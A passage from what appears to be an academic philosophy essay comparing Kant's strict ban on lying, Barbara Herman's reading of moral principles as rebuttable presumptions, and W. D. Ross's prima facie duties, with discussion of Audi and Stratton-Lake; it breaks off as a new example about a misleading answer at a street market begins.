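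Kant thought the householder owes truthfulness to himself, which is a serious problem for Herman's later argument that the murderer's purpose undercuts the reason against lying to him. The murderer's purpose makes no difference to a duty the householder owes himself. Herman's argument may work if the householder instead owes truthfulness to his listener, or to everyone who relies on honest speech.

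The strict duty can also be defended on the grounds that people deceive themselves. Kant thought the worst lies are the ones people tell themselves about their motives, since nobody can become virtuous while deceiving herself about why she acts. People often mistake their own motives, so a householder can't be sure he is lying purely out of concern for his friend, and each lie he excuses makes the next easier to excuse.

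Uncertainty about our motives is a good reason to distrust convenient excuses, but honesty can be convenient too. If the murderer is threatening the householder, telling the truth may save the householder's own life. He could betray his friend out of fear and tell himself that he was respecting the moral law. This uncertainty gives him reason to examine both choices, but it does not show that he must always choose honesty.

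Sánchez Polo (2026), reviewing Timmermann's book in *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths*, reports that Timmermann thinks a virtuous householder would not regard lying as an option. The householder would look for a truthful way to protect his friend, perhaps by saying something true but misleading. Timmermann also warns that relaxing an absolute constraint leads either to arbitrary distinctions or to judging acts by their consequences.

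Herman agrees that deliberation begins with lying ruled out, but disagrees about whether it can become an option again once every truthful answer has failed. Her exclusion of self-interested reasons has a rationale that does not depend on consequences, so the warning about arbitrary distinctions applies less to it than to her 2024 account, which sets no clear standard for rebuttal.

Korsgaard's proposal that the ban on lying applies only in an ideal world without evil would also permit a lie to protect the friend, but it departs even further from Kant's text.

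### Duties cannot conflict, but their grounds can

The paragraph at 6:224 of the *Metaphysics of Morals* is the main evidence on the other side. Kant first argues that a conflict of duties is inconceivable. A duty is an action that is objectively necessary, and two opposed rules cannot both be necessary at the same time. If it is a duty to follow one, following the other is not a duty and is even contrary to duty.

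Kant allows that a person may have two grounds of obligation (*rationes obligandi*) in a rule she sets herself, one of which is not sufficient to bind her. When two such grounds conflict, he says, "the stronger ground of obligation prevails", not the stronger obligation.

A ground is a consideration that can make an action a duty. Sam has promised to mind Mia's shop on Saturday, but his mother falls ill and needs him that day. His promise is a ground for going to the shop, and his mother's need is a ground for going to her. If her need is the stronger ground, his only duty is to go to her. He doesn't also have a weaker duty to mind the shop, because a ground that is outweighed in a situation never produces a duty in that situation.

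Kant gives no example in the paragraph and does not explain how to measure a ground's strength. Interpreters have filled these gaps differently, and a student thesis, *The Good Will as the highest moral ideal* (Ramak 2025), compares two of them. O'Neill thinks that grounds belong to a particular agent's maxims and translates *rationes obligandi* as "obligating reasons". When an agent cannot include both reasons in his maxim, no rule gives him a perfect answer, and he has to use judgment. Andrea Esser thinks that applying the categorical imperative settles the matter before the agent has any obligation, by showing either that one ground does not bind him at all or that the other is stronger.

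Ramak objects that Esser cannot explain why Sam would regret letting Mia down. Esser can say that Sam regrets not being able to make everyone happy, but his regret seems to be about Mia in particular, to whom he made a promise.

O'Neill also holds that two prohibitions can never conflict, since refraining from one thing never prevents refraining from another. Firmus's situation casts some doubt on this. If the messengers ask about the man's actual hiding place and silence would confirm their suspicion, Firmus may have no way to avoid both lying and betraying him. Augustine did not think that silence was good enough, though one could reply that Firmus betrays nobody by keeping silent, because the messengers draw their own conclusions.

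On another measure of strength, the ground of a perfect duty is always stronger than that of an imperfect one. The householder would then have to tell the truth, since truthfulness is a perfect duty and helping is an imperfect one. Salam (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*, attributes this ranking to Kant but argues that Kant was not entitled to it. Salam finds twelve ways in which Kant distinguishes the two classes, including whether a duty leaves latitude, whether other people have a corresponding right, and whether it prescribes actions or ends. Salam concludes that none of them shows that perfect duties must always take precedence.

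Because a duty to help allows latitude, it can often wait, so there is good reason to keep a promise today and give to charity tomorrow. But that reasoning doesn't support keeping the promise when somebody is drowning and nobody else is near. Salam concludes that perfect duties sometimes override imperfect ones, and that otherwise the agent is free to choose between them.

*Can Kant tell us what to do?* (2023) holds that a duty always binds. On this view, someone who can save only some of the people on two railway tracks must still strive to save everyone, and what counts as striving depends on the wider situation. She might divert the trolley while hoping that the people she has saved can warn the others. This respects the necessity of duty, but it is hard to reconcile with 6:224, where Kant says that one of two conflicting grounds might not produce a duty.

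### Herman's argument in "Obligation and Performance"

Herman's 1990 essay uses the distinction between duties and grounds to explain moral conflict. Hrubiznyi (2025), in *Herman vs. Kant*, sets out its main claims, which form an argument in five steps:

1. In a moral conflict, an agent faces two moral requirements and cannot meet both. The conflict does not cancel either requirement, and the agent may not drop one simply because she wants to.
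2. Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so that nobody ought to do what she cannot do. If this applies to particular acts, it is hard to see how both requirements could remain in force.
3. The principle also has a wide reading, on which people can have obligations only to do kinds of action that they are able to do. Keeping promises and caring for parents are both things that Sam can do. The wide reading therefore allows both requirements, even if he cannot meet them on the same Saturday.
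4. He still has a practical problem, which he solves by deliberating. He begins with several grounds of obligation and ends with one obligation.
5. A ground holds the field of deliberation when no other relevant moral fact in the agent's circumstances rebuts it.

Finally, Hrubiznyi draws on Michael Rohlf, a historian of philosophy, to connect Herman's presumptions with Kant's grounds of obligation. Rohlf reports Herman's view that, to establish a duty not to lie, we would have to show that nothing could ever justify a lie. The universalization test cannot show that, so agents can learn from the presumptions it produces only what grounds of obligation they have. Respect for humanity then has to determine their duty.

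This explains how Herman can agree with Kant that duties have no exceptions. Sam's duty on Saturday is whatever he must do once he has finished deliberating, so nothing remains to rebut it. Only the grounds can be rebutted. But on this account the principle against lying that people teach their children is not a duty in Kant's strict sense, although Kant often called it a duty.

### Replies from Timmermann and Hrubiznyi

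Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, agrees with Herman about a good deal. He also thinks that genuine moral dilemmas are impossible for Kant and that conflicts arise only between grounds, which are defeasible. In his view, a ground is more than an apparent reason because it results from a valid argument that the agent correctly applies to her situation. Sam therefore has good reason to regret missing Saturday, even if he was right to miss it.

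But Timmermann concludes that the principle that "ought" implies "can" remains intact. This makes the wide reading in Herman's third step look unnecessary. If Sam has two grounds but only one duty, he is not required to do the impossible, even when the principle applies to particular acts. Herman's fourth and fifth steps are enough to explain Sam's situation. Hrubiznyi describes Timmermann as worried that applying the principle to particular acts weakens obligations, which is hard to reconcile with Timmermann's own conclusion.

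Their other disagreement matters more for lying. Timmermann holds that grounds conflict only within ethical duty, and he distinguishes wide duties, which do not bind immediately and without restriction, from strict ones. According to Sánchez Polo, Timmermann argues that Herman's appeal to ends and Paton's reinterpretation of perfect duties both disregard the structure of Kant's system. On his reading, Sam can use 6:224 to choose between two people who need his help, but the householder cannot use it to choose between honesty and his friend's life.

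The text gives him mixed support. Kant's example of one duty limiting another, love of parents and love of neighbour, involves two wide duties. But the paragraph at 6:224 belongs to a list of concepts that Kant describes as common to the legal and ethical parts of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, and he does not say there that only wide duties have grounds that can be overridden.

The publication dates are harder for Herman to explain. Wright notes that Kant published the legal part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* in January 1797 and the essay on lying that September. The passage on grounds is in the general introduction, which appeared in the January volume. Kant could have applied it in the essay, because Constant's example sets truthfulness against a friend's life, but he never asks which ground is stronger. He treats truthfulness as a duty from the start and the friend's death as an accident.

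Hrubiznyi grants that Herman makes Kant's ethics easier to apply to complicated situations, but he thinks adapting universal norms to so many contexts makes it hard to keep moral principles consistent. In the murderer case, he presents her as balancing truthfulness against a higher principle of protecting life.

Hrubiznyi's reading does not fit Herman's early view very well. In the 1993 essays she denied that sustaining life can justify violating someone's agency and rejected the picture of deliberation as comparing weights. But the reading is understandable, because Kant says that the stronger ground prevails, and strength is naturally something one compares. To avoid balancing, Herman has to explain "stronger" in some other way, for instance by saying that one ground shows the other to be irrelevant.

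### Whether a ground of obligation is a presumption

Herman's connection between grounds and presumptions is attractive because both can give way, but an agent cannot set either aside just because of what she wants. Sam's preference for a day at the beach is not a ground of obligation, so it cannot compete with his promise. Herman's early account of presumptions also excluded self-interested reasons.

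But a ground is a consideration, such as the fact that Sam has promised, whereas a presumption is a rule about what to do given that consideration. The ground corresponds to *P* in Ullmann-Margalit's notation, Pres(*P*, *Q*), where *P* is the fact that raises the presumption. Someone can accept that promises are grounds of obligation without accepting any rule about where deliberation should start.

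A presumption would favor one ground from the start, but in Kant's paragraph the two grounds enter on equal terms and the stronger one prevails. Suppose Sam has promised to go to the shop, but his mother has a slight cold and would enjoy his company, and he cannot tell which ground is stronger. If his promise sets a presumption, he should go, because he has found no sufficient reason to stay away. If he has only Kant's statement about grounds, he does not know what to do.

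A rebutted presumption also differs from a losing ground of obligation in that it did settle what to do until someone rebutted it. Kant says the losing ground was "not sufficient" to put the person under obligation in the first place. Herman could reply that Kant is describing the result of deliberation, not how it begins. That is possible, but then the presumption that deliberation starts from is her own addition.

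The paragraph at 6:224 shows that Kant accepted that some moral considerations can be overridden. This is equally compatible with treating some of them as sources of presumptions and with simply weighing them, as Ross does.

### Whether Kant meant the test to decide cases

Herman's early account also assumes that agents use the universalization test to work out what they may do. There is some evidence that Kant had a different purpose for the test. In 1786, a year after the *Groundwork*, Gottlob August Tittel complained that its supreme principle was an empty formula. He argued that nobody could learn from it what was right without adding facts about the consequences of actions, and he asked whether Kant's whole reform of ethics amounted to a new formula.

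Kant answered in a note at 5:8 of the *Critique of Practical Reason* by asking who would want to introduce a new principle of morality, as if the world had been ignorant of duty until then. He was content to have supplied a formula, and added that mathematicians know how valuable a formula can be. He did not try to show that the formula could generate duties.

The four examples in the *Groundwork* fit this answer fairly well. The man who considers a false promise is desperate for money, and the man who neglects his talents prefers an easy life. Both are tempted to ignore a duty they can easily recognise. Kant says at 4:405 that people tend to argue against strict moral laws and adjust them to their wishes, and that this is why ordinary people need moral philosophy. On this interpretation, the formula helps people resist their own excuses rather than discover their duties.

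The evidence is mixed. Kant says at 5:8 that a mathematical formula determines precisely what to do to solve a problem, which sounds like a procedure. At 4:403 he asks whether a lying promise is consistent with duty and recommends universalizing the maxim as the quickest reliable way to find out. He evidently thought someone could use the test to check a particular plan, whatever his main purpose was in the four examples.

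If Kant didn't mean to derive duties from the test, Herman's early derivation of presumptions is her own construction, and her later denial that there is any "categorical imperative procedure" is closer to his text. Defenders of the strict reading then cannot claim that Kant used the test to prove a general ban on lying, so they have to rely on what he said about lying itself.

### What Kant's view of judgment adds

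Even exceptionless principles take judgment to apply, so Kant's point that rules cannot fully govern their own application does not show that his moral principles can give way. Someone who believes that every lie is wrong must still decide whether a vague answer, a joke or a conventional courtesy is a lie. She may find this difficult without doubting that every lie is wrong.

Kant also leaves more to judgment in some areas than in others. Wright explains that legal duties must specify the outward action precisely, or nobody could rightly enforce them. Ethical duties such as helping others leave what Kant calls a "playroom" for free choice (6:390), and deciding how to use it can take considerable judgment. Even in the casuistical questions of the Doctrine of Virtue, some of which concern lying, Kant asks open questions and does not state exceptions.

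Kant's view of judgment therefore supports Herman's later account of the open-ended parts of duties more than it supports rebuttable presumptions. Someone who judges how to care for a borrowed book is carrying out a requirement, whereas someone who judges that they may lie to a murderer is setting one aside, and the limits of rules were not enough for Kant to allow that.

### What Kant said and what his principles require

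| Passage | What Kant wrote | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| *Groundwork* 4:389 | The command not to lie binds all rational beings, and judgment must tell where laws apply | Neither |
| *Groundwork* 4:421, note | Perfect duties allow no exception in favour of inclination | Both, since Herman also excludes such exceptions |
| *Groundwork* 4:424 | Wrongdoers make exceptions for themselves | Both, for self-serving exceptions |
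| *Metaphysics of Morals* 6:224 | Duties cannot conflict, but grounds can, and the stronger prevails | Considerations that can lose, though not specifically presumptions |
| *Metaphysics of Morals* 6:390 | One maxim of duty may limit another | Moral limits on wide duties |
| Doctrine of Virtue on lying | A liar violates a duty to himself | Strict, for lying |
| Essay of 1797, 8:425–430 | Truthfulness is unconditional, even towards a murderer | Strict, for lying |

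The strict reading is right about what Kant said on lying. The evidence for it is weaker for other perfect duties, because he did not defend them all in the same absolute terms. The essay on lying does not show that he thought a promise to meet a friend for lunch was equally unconditional.

Kant's principles may not commit him to rejecting every exception. In his 1797 essay on lying, he says that exceptions destroy a principle's universality. This is true of exceptions that people make only for themselves, but "do not lie, except to stop a murder" can apply to everyone just as "do not lie" can. Kant needs a further reason to prefer the simpler principle, and the categorical imperative does not obviously supply one.

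The argument about contracts does not supply it either. If everyone lied to murderers to protect their victims, murderers would stop asking or stop believing the answers. Other people could go on signing leases and repaying loans. Kant's argument works only against someone who lies whenever it suits him.

His argument from the duty to oneself is harder to dismiss. At 6:429 Kant says that a liar uses his power of speech against its natural purpose, which is to communicate his thoughts. If speech has this purpose, and if using it for anything else is degrading, then even a householder who lies to a murderer degrades himself. But someone could accept the categorical imperative and reject both claims. She might think a man who risks his life to deceive a murderer shows more respect for humanity, including his own, than one who reveals where his friend is hiding.

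Kant's principles therefore do not commit him to an exceptionless ban on lying. They do exclude exceptions that people make to suit themselves, and this part of the presumption reading has the firmest basis in his texts. The burden of proof has weaker support, the best of which is his remark at 4:405 that people tend to reason their way out of strict moral laws.

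## Ross's prima facie duties and attempts to join them to Kant

Kant's remark that the stronger ground of obligation prevails nearly summarizes W. D. Ross's moral theory, although Ross thought Kant was wrong about exceptions. Ross (1877–1971), an Oxford philosopher and leading scholar of Aristotle, argued in *The Right and the Good* (Ross 1930) that several kinds of fact can make an act a duty and that no general rule determines which should prevail when they conflict. Some later philosophers have accepted most of this theory and tried to fit the categorical imperative into it.

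### What makes acts right

Ross's main opponents were the ideal utilitarians G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, who held that an act is right if it produces at least as much good as any other act open to the agent. Ross objected that someone who keeps a promise because she thinks she ought to is usually thinking about her past promise, not about getting the best results. He imagined that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with all other consequences equal. The utilitarian has to recommend breaking the promise, and Ross thought that on reflection we would disagree.

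Utilitarians can answer that broken promises damage trust, so the other consequences are never equal. Ross replies by including trust in the calculation. Suppose keeping the promise does *x* units of good by strengthening trust, and breaking it does *y* units of harm by weakening trust. If breaking it would produce slightly more than 1,000 + *x* + *y* units of immediate good, the utilitarian must again recommend breaking it for a tiny gain. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. He thinks the duty to keep it remains, even though nobody else's trust is at stake.

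For Ross, other people are more than possible recipients of good. They may also be our creditors, friends or children, and each of these relations can give rise to a duty. His provisional list contains seven kinds:

- fidelity, or keeping promises
- reparation, or making up for wrongs one has done
- gratitude, or returning services one has received
- justice, or bringing about a distribution of happiness that fits people's merit
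- beneficence, or making other people's condition better
- self-improvement, in virtue or intelligence
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

Ross then shortens the list to five basic duties by making self-improvement and justice part of beneficence. Improving oneself is a way of producing good because virtue and knowledge are good whoever has them. Bringing about a just distribution of happiness is also a way of producing good.

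Ross derives truthfulness from two of the five duties, so he does not list it separately. A lie normally injures the person who hears it, and people who enter a conversation implicitly promise to say what they think.

### Prima facie duty and duty proper

By "prima facie duty", Ross meant "an objective fact involved in the nature of the situation", which remains a fact even when something else matters more. He apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" means "at first sight", which could wrongly suggest that such a duty only appears to be a duty until someone looks more closely.

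If Sam has promised to mind Mia's shop and his mother then falls ill, Ross holds that the promise still counts, even if Sam is right to break it. If a prima facie duty were only an appearance, his mother's illness would show that the promise had never counted. Because it does still count, Sam should feel compunction, though not shame, and should make it up to Mia somehow.

Ross defines a prima facie duty in terms of duty proper, which is what the agent actually ought to do. An act is a prima facie duty if it belongs to a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty proper if it did not also belong to some other morally significant kind. If Sam goes to his mother, his act is prima facie right because it helps her and prima facie wrong because it breaks a promise. Its prima facie rightness and wrongness each depend on one feature of the act, but whether Sam ought to go depends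 on all its features.

Ross holds that the right act is the available one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but he gives no method for measuring either.

Ross compares moral principles with laws of nature. Gravity tends to move a body in a certain direction, but how the body moves depends on all the forces acting on it. The law of gravity has no exceptions because it describes only the tendency. Similarly, "breaking a promise is prima facie wrong" is true of every broken promise, including those that people are right to break.

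Ross admits that the comparison is imperfect, because gravity causes movement, while breaking a promise does not cause wrongness. He thinks the connection between breaking a promise and wrongness is more like the connection between two properties of a triangle. In *Theories about the Ground of Rightness*, a lecture in his later book *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he adopts "responsibility" as a better word for a prima facie duty.

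### How people know what to do

Ross thinks the principles of prima facie duty are self-evident, though not to everyone straight away. A child learns that two matches and two matches make four, then that two balls and two balls on a wire make four, and eventually sees that two and two must always make four. Ross says that people likewise begin by seeing that it is right to keep particular promises. Once they are mature enough to think in general terms, they see that keeping any promise is prima facie right.

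Ross can offer no proof to someone who denies this and can only ask the person to think again. He treats the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics, much as sense perceptions are the data of science. Some convictions are mistaken, but he would reject one only when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. This gives him a reason to distrust any theory that requires people to give up a firm conviction for the sake of simplicity. His appeal to these convictions is less persuasive to critics who think that educated people have often shared the prejudices of their time.

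Judgments about duty proper are much less certain. Sam cannot just see that he ought to go to his mother, since he sees a reason on each side. He cannot deduce it from the principles either, because they do not assign weights to the reasons. Ross compares this with judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others, since nobody can calculate its overall beauty. Sam should study the situation as fully as he can until he forms a considered opinion, and accept that he is taking a moral risk. Ross quotes Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception.

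Although no rule ranks the duties, Ross makes some general comparisons. He thinks promises, reparation and gratitude usually bind more strictly than beneficence, and that it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them. In the *Summary* that closes his 1939 book, he adds that an explicit, deliberate promise binds more than a casual one, and an earlier promise more than a later one that conflicts with it. But he thinks our judgment is uncertain when we weigh a promise against the good we could do by breaking it, and that conscientious people will sometimes disagree.

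### Why Ross thinks Kant overshot

Ross agrees with Kant that the duty to keep a promise does not depend on the results of keeping it, but he objects to the claim that such duties have no exceptions. If telling the truth were always right and hurting someone were always wrong, telling a truth that hurts someone would be both right and wrong. Ross concludes that at least one of these rules must have exceptions, and that on reflection we do not believe either rule holds without exception.

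A Kantian could reply that the duty not to hurt people is weaker and gives way to truthfulness. In *The Knowledge of What Is Right*, another lecture from the 1939 book, Ross answers that even duties Kant regarded as absolute can conflict, as when a person cannot keep one promise without breaking another. If Sam has forgotten an earlier promise to drive a neighbour to the airport on Saturday morning, he cannot resolve the conflict by putting perfect duties ahead of imperfect ones. Kant can use his distinction between duties and grounds to say that only one of the promises obliges Sam, but he then concedes that something else can keep a promise from binding.

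Ross's deeper objection is that an act's rightness does not follow from one description of it, because the same act may have other features that count against it. A triangle with two equal sides, by contrast, must have two equal angles, whatever its size or colour. Ross therefore rejects the view, which he attributes to Kant, that we can know with certainty whether an act is right from its falling under a universalizable rule.

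This is a good argument against inferring "this lie is wrong" from a general ban on lying. It is less decisive against the universalization test itself, because a maxim states the agent's circumstances and purpose as well as the type of action. A Kantian can include Sam's sick mother in the maxim before testing it, but then, like Herman, needs a way to exclude irrelevant details.

Ross's view is closer to Kant's than his criticism suggests. In the *Summary*, he says that Kant would have been right if he had insisted only that an act breaking such a rule be "viewed with suspicion until it can justify itself" by appeal to another rule of the same type. Ross wrote this more than fifty years before Herman described principles as presumptions.

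### The charge of an unconnected heap

Critics soon complained that Ross had listed duties without explaining how they were related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), H. W. B. Joseph objected in 1931 that our obligations are not "a heap of unrelated obligations". Forty years later John Rawls called this kind of theory half a conception, because discussion ends if nobody can say how to weigh the principles.

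David McNaughton defends Ross in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties*, pointing out that Ross explains many ordinary duties by a few basic ones. The duty to obey the law, for example, comes from gratitude for what one's country has provided, an implicit promise to obey made by living there, and the good that its laws do. The duty is weaker where one of these is missing, as when a government's laws do no good.

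The same structure allows people to argue about the list. A critic can remove a duty by showing that it is a case of another one, as Ross did with self-improvement, but to add a duty she has to find something morally important that the others don't explain. The philosopher David Phillips, who is sympathetic to Ross, thinks the list would be better without non-maleficence. He asks how it can be wrong to harm one person if doing so would save two others from the same harm, and he tries to find another explanation of what is bad about harming people.

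McNaughton also shows how a derived duty can disappear. Players of the card game Cheat have to lie, but they have agreed to this and nobody is injured, so neither source of the duty of truthfulness applies. A habitual liar has refused to take part in the usual agreement, which releases others from their side of it. Ross thought the duty not to lie was much weaker without that agreement.

Ross concluded that the householder may lie to the murderer at the door because the good this does greatly outweighs the harm. His account of lying suggests another reason. A man who demands information so that he can kill somebody is not taking part in a conversation on the usual terms, so the householder may have made him no implicit promise to tell the truth.

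This kind of explanation can be hard to limit. The philosopher W. A. Pickard-Cambridge imagined a rich miser who poses as a pauper and persuades someone to promise him money. Ross answered that the promise was void because the miser had broken the implied agreement to tell the truth. The encyclopedia's objection is that a seller need not tell a buyer everything about the goods, so Ross has to explain what the agreement covers. A utilitarian can say that it covers fraud because honouring fraudulent promises does no good in general.

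Some critics say that the basic duties themselves are unconnected. McNaughton replies that Euclid's geometry is a system even though it has five axioms. This answers the complaint that a theory needs a single principle, but the comparison fails on the point that worried Rawls. Ross's five duties often conflict and do not entail what anyone should do, whereas Euclid's axioms never conflict and are together enough to prove his theorems.

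Ross also had a reply to Rawls's complaint. Moore thought that knowledge and pleasure were both good, so he too had to judge which was better in a particular case, without a formula. The reply is fair to Moore, but it only shows that Moore had the same problem.

McNaughton finds more guidance in Ross than most critics do. If promises matter independently of the good they do, a slight gain cannot justify breaking one, because the gain must also outweigh the duty of fidelity. Similarly, killing one person to save another is wrong because the two lives roughly balance and the duty of non-maleficence also counts against killing. Neither conclusion requires ranking the duties.

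Ross may have meant something stronger, since he says that beneficence prevails over a promise only when the good is very great and the promise "comparatively trivial". On one reading, no amount of good could justify breaking a sufficiently solemn promise. McNaughton finds this view unattractive for promises but more plausible for serious harms such as killing an innocent child. A theory of prima facie duties could then contain something close to an absolute prohibition.

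### Audi's Kantian intuitionism

Robert Audi tries to answer the heap charge by deriving Ross's duties from Kant's formula of humanity, the version of the categorical imperative that requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Ross would have resisted this, because he thought self-evident principles could not be proved. In *On Audi's Marriage of Ross and Kant*, Thomas Hurka finds Audi persuasive that a proposition may need no proof and still have one, and that the proof can give us additional reason to believe it.

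Audi keeps Ross's principles as ones a thoughtful person can know directly, and adds that the formula of humanity explains and supports them, because keeping promises, avoiding injury and helping people are all ways of treating persons as ends. According to a review of Audi's 2004 book *The Good in the Right* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this position depends on a softer notion of self-evidence than Ross seems to have had.

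Audi (2015), in *Kantian Intuitionism as a Framework for the Justification of Moral Judgments*, explains Kant's humanity formula without using moral terms, so that people can apply it without already knowing what is right. To treat someone merely as a means is roughly to use them while being disposed not to care about anything except their usefulness. His example is an employer who orders a timid employee to do a risky job, intending to let him struggle alone even if it becomes highly dangerous. To treat someone as an end is mainly to act for that person's good for its own sake.

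One objection is that the categorical imperative determines what people must do overall, so merely prima facie duties cannot follow from it. Audi replies that each of Ross's principles may identify something a person must consider to apply the imperative. He doubts that anyone could apply it well without considering promises, needs and possible harms.

In a conflict, the formula gives the agent an additional reason. Audi imagines a woman who could get a man to do great good for a third person by making him a promise she doesn't intend to keep. Beneficence is a reason to make the promise, and truthfulness is a reason not to. If she also doesn't care what he will lose when she breaks it, she would be treating him merely as a means, or nearly so. That is a further reason not to make the promise, although Audi says it may not be decisive.

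This additional reason may partly repeat Ross's duties. Fidelity and non-maleficence already count against a false promise because it deceives the man and causes him a loss. Audi can reply that the woman's indifference to him is a further wrong, but many conflicts involve no such indifference. Sam uses nobody whether he goes to the shop or to his mother, so the ban on treating people merely as means does not help him choose. Nor does the requirement to treat people as ends, because he could treat either woman as an end by going to her.

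An earlier version of Audi's essay, *Kantian intuitionism as a framework for the justification of moral judgements* (2012), ends with weighting principles meant to make the theory easier to apply. Audi does not expect them to replace practical wisdom, and he thinks no plausible theory could make every conflict easy to resolve.

McNaughton wonders whether duties derived from a single source would still be distinct. If keeping promises and helping people both matter only as ways of respecting persons, Sam could ask which choice shows more respect, and Ross's several considerations would become one. Audi can avoid this by treating the formula as support for principles that are also credible on their own. But the more independent the principles are, the less the formula unifies them. English's *A Kantian Intuitionism* (2026) also argues that the two theories complement each other.

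### Stratton-Lake on acting from duty

Philip Stratton-Lake, who edited the 2002 edition of *The Right and the Good*, combines the theories differently. His *Kant, Duty, and Moral Worth* (2000) is about why good people act as they do, and uses Ross to answer a familiar complaint about Kant.

Kant held that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. This seems wrong about someone who visits a friend in hospital. If she says she came because it was her duty, her friend may reasonably wish she had come for his sake. Ross similarly objected that direct devotion to another person can also have moral worth.

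Stratton-Lake starts from the idea that a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Suppose a woman should visit a friend because the friend is lonely and ill, or because she promised to come. If she says "It is my duty", she is stating the conclusion these facts support, not adding another fact in its favour. Her primary motive should therefore be her friend's need or her promise. Duty is a secondary motive, in that she is committed to doing what morality requires and would not make the visit if it were wrong.

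Ross's theory fits this account because prima facie duties can supply the primary motives. Stratton-Lake and other interpreters understand these duties as moral reasons, which explains how they can be real without being duties proper. Ross also separated the rightness of an act from the goodness of its motive, holding that people have a duty to do certain acts but no duty to do them from certain motives. His account of right action therefore leaves room for a Kantian account of moral worth.

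Stratton-Lake gives the categorical imperative a different role than Audi does. In his view, the moral law's role is transcendental, Kant's term for what concerns the conditions that make something possible. It helps to explain how facts about promises and needs can give people moral reasons at all, but it is not itself one of the reasons that make an act right.

When duties conflict, the law therefore adds no weight to either one. Sam has to compare his promise with his mother's need just as Ross would have him do, and his commitment to duty ensures only that he acts on the result. A follower of Ross could accept this and still ask why the law is necessary, since Ross thought that making a promise is enough to create a moral claim.

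## Whether the presumption reading differs from Ross's pluralism

Ross thought Kant should have asked only that people view an act that breaks a moral rule with suspicion until it is shown to be justified. Herman's presumptions require much the same thing. If she and Ross also agree about which acts can be justified, her theory may differ from his only in its Kantian framing.

### The charge against Herman

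The charge that Herman's view is no different from Ross's is hardest to answer for her 2024 lecture. In the lecture, an urgent concern for privacy can justify a lie, but no rule determines when it does, so the agent has to judge, as on Ross's theory. When Ruth lies to a curious colleague to keep Ana's pregnancy secret, Ross and Herman could both approve and disagree only about how to describe what she did.

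A follower of Ross can also imitate a presumption by adjusting weights, for example by giving truthfulness so much weight that people rarely have sufficient reason to lie. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties* describes Ross's own view in similar terms. On this reading, a less weighty duty starts with "an initial handicap" and can override a weightier one only if a lot is at stake. To show that her theory is different, Herman needs a feature that no choice of weights could reproduce, or at least no choice that Ross would have a reason to make.

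### Four points of comparison

| | Ross | Herman |
|---|---|---|
| Where principles come from | Five self-evident duties | The value of rational agency |
| What sets a principle aside | A weightier consideration | A justification of the right kind |
| What the agent owes afterwards | Amends, because the principle still counts | It depends on how the principle gave way |
| What follows if nothing speaks against the principle | The agent must follow it | The agent must follow it |

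Having one source does not by itself resolve conflicts. A father who cares only about his daughters' welfare still has to choose when both need him at the same time. Utilitarians also start from one value, but they propose to measure it, and Herman does not.

A single source does limit which considerations matter. In a passage Wilson quotes, Herman says that satisfying people's desires cannot by itself obligate anyone, and that well-being matters because of its connection with rational agency. Ross thinks pleasure is good in itself, so for him the chance to please a stranger is always some reason to act.

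Herman's view also makes each duty harder to understand on its own. Vaccarino Bremner gives the example of a city that has failed to provide the public housing it owes people. On Herman's view, someone who wants to help the homeless there may do better to press for political change than to take a family in, because private help has to fit with what the state owes. Ross would treat these as two ways of doing good and ask which does more.

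Herman's early account differs most from Ross's on the second point, what sets a principle aside. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, the philosopher David Owens holds that a binding obligation makes it reasonable to leave various considerations against performing it out of deliberation. For example, a dog show judge whose sister has entered her spaniel leaves his wish to please her out of the judging entirely, rather than giving it a small weight. Herman's early presumptions exclude self-interest in the same way. Owens adds that if obligations can conflict, the excluded considerations may include other obligations. Herman does not go that far in her lecture, since Ruth has to consider both privacy and truthfulness.

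Ross excludes no consideration that has moral weight. According to McNaughton, Ross's view implies that even someone who thinks no benefit could justify killing an innocent child must accept that the benefit is a reason in favour of the killing, though never a strong enough one.

The moral remainder is what the agent still owes after a principle gives way. Ross says that someone who rightly breaks a promise should make it up to the other person, but his duty of reparation does not quite explain why, because that duty is to correct a wrong one has done, and breaking the promise was right overall. The better explanation is that the promise still counts, so the agent should do the next best thing for the person she promised.

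Herman describes different ways for a principle to give way, and these suggest different remainders, though she does not set out a single account of them. If Sam's house floods, his obligation to mind Mia's shop lapses, and he owes her little more than a phone call. If Ruth justifiably misleads an innocent caller, she has still taken over a decision that belonged to the caller, so she should explain herself when she safely can. If she violates a strict requirement to protect someone's privacy, she may owe at least as much as Ross would require.

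Herman also thinks people can have something left to do even when they have broken no duty. Suppose a woman helps her neighbour today but does not want to continue tomorrow. The neighbour has no right to more help, but the woman should talk to him about her limits and perhaps help him find someone else. Ross could recommend this as a way of doing good, but he would have to compare it with everything else she could do with her time.

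Ross and Herman agree that an agent must follow a principle when there is no reason against it. But on Ross's view she always has something else to consider. McNaughton points out that beneficence is relevant to every choice, because every choice affects how much good there is. A woman on her way to keep a lunch date could therefore always ask whether she would do more good elsewhere, even if the answer is usually obvious. With a presumption in favour of keeping promises, she can go to lunch without asking this, unless something in the situation needs her attention.

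In *Deliberative Rhetoric*, the rhetoric scholar Christian Kock (2017) rejects the idea of presumption in practical reasoning because he thinks it is too "binary", in that a person either has the burden of proof or does not. Herman could let the burden vary, so that a serious lie needs a better justification than a trivial one. But the more finely the burden varies, the more it resembles an initial weight, and the closer her view comes to Ross's.

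### A lie that benefits a stranger

Nadia restores pottery. At a street market, a rich collector asks her whether a vase on one of the stalls is an antique. She can see that it is modern. If she says it is old, he will pay the stallholder £50,000, which he will never miss. Nadia doesn't know the stallholder and will gain nothing from the sale.

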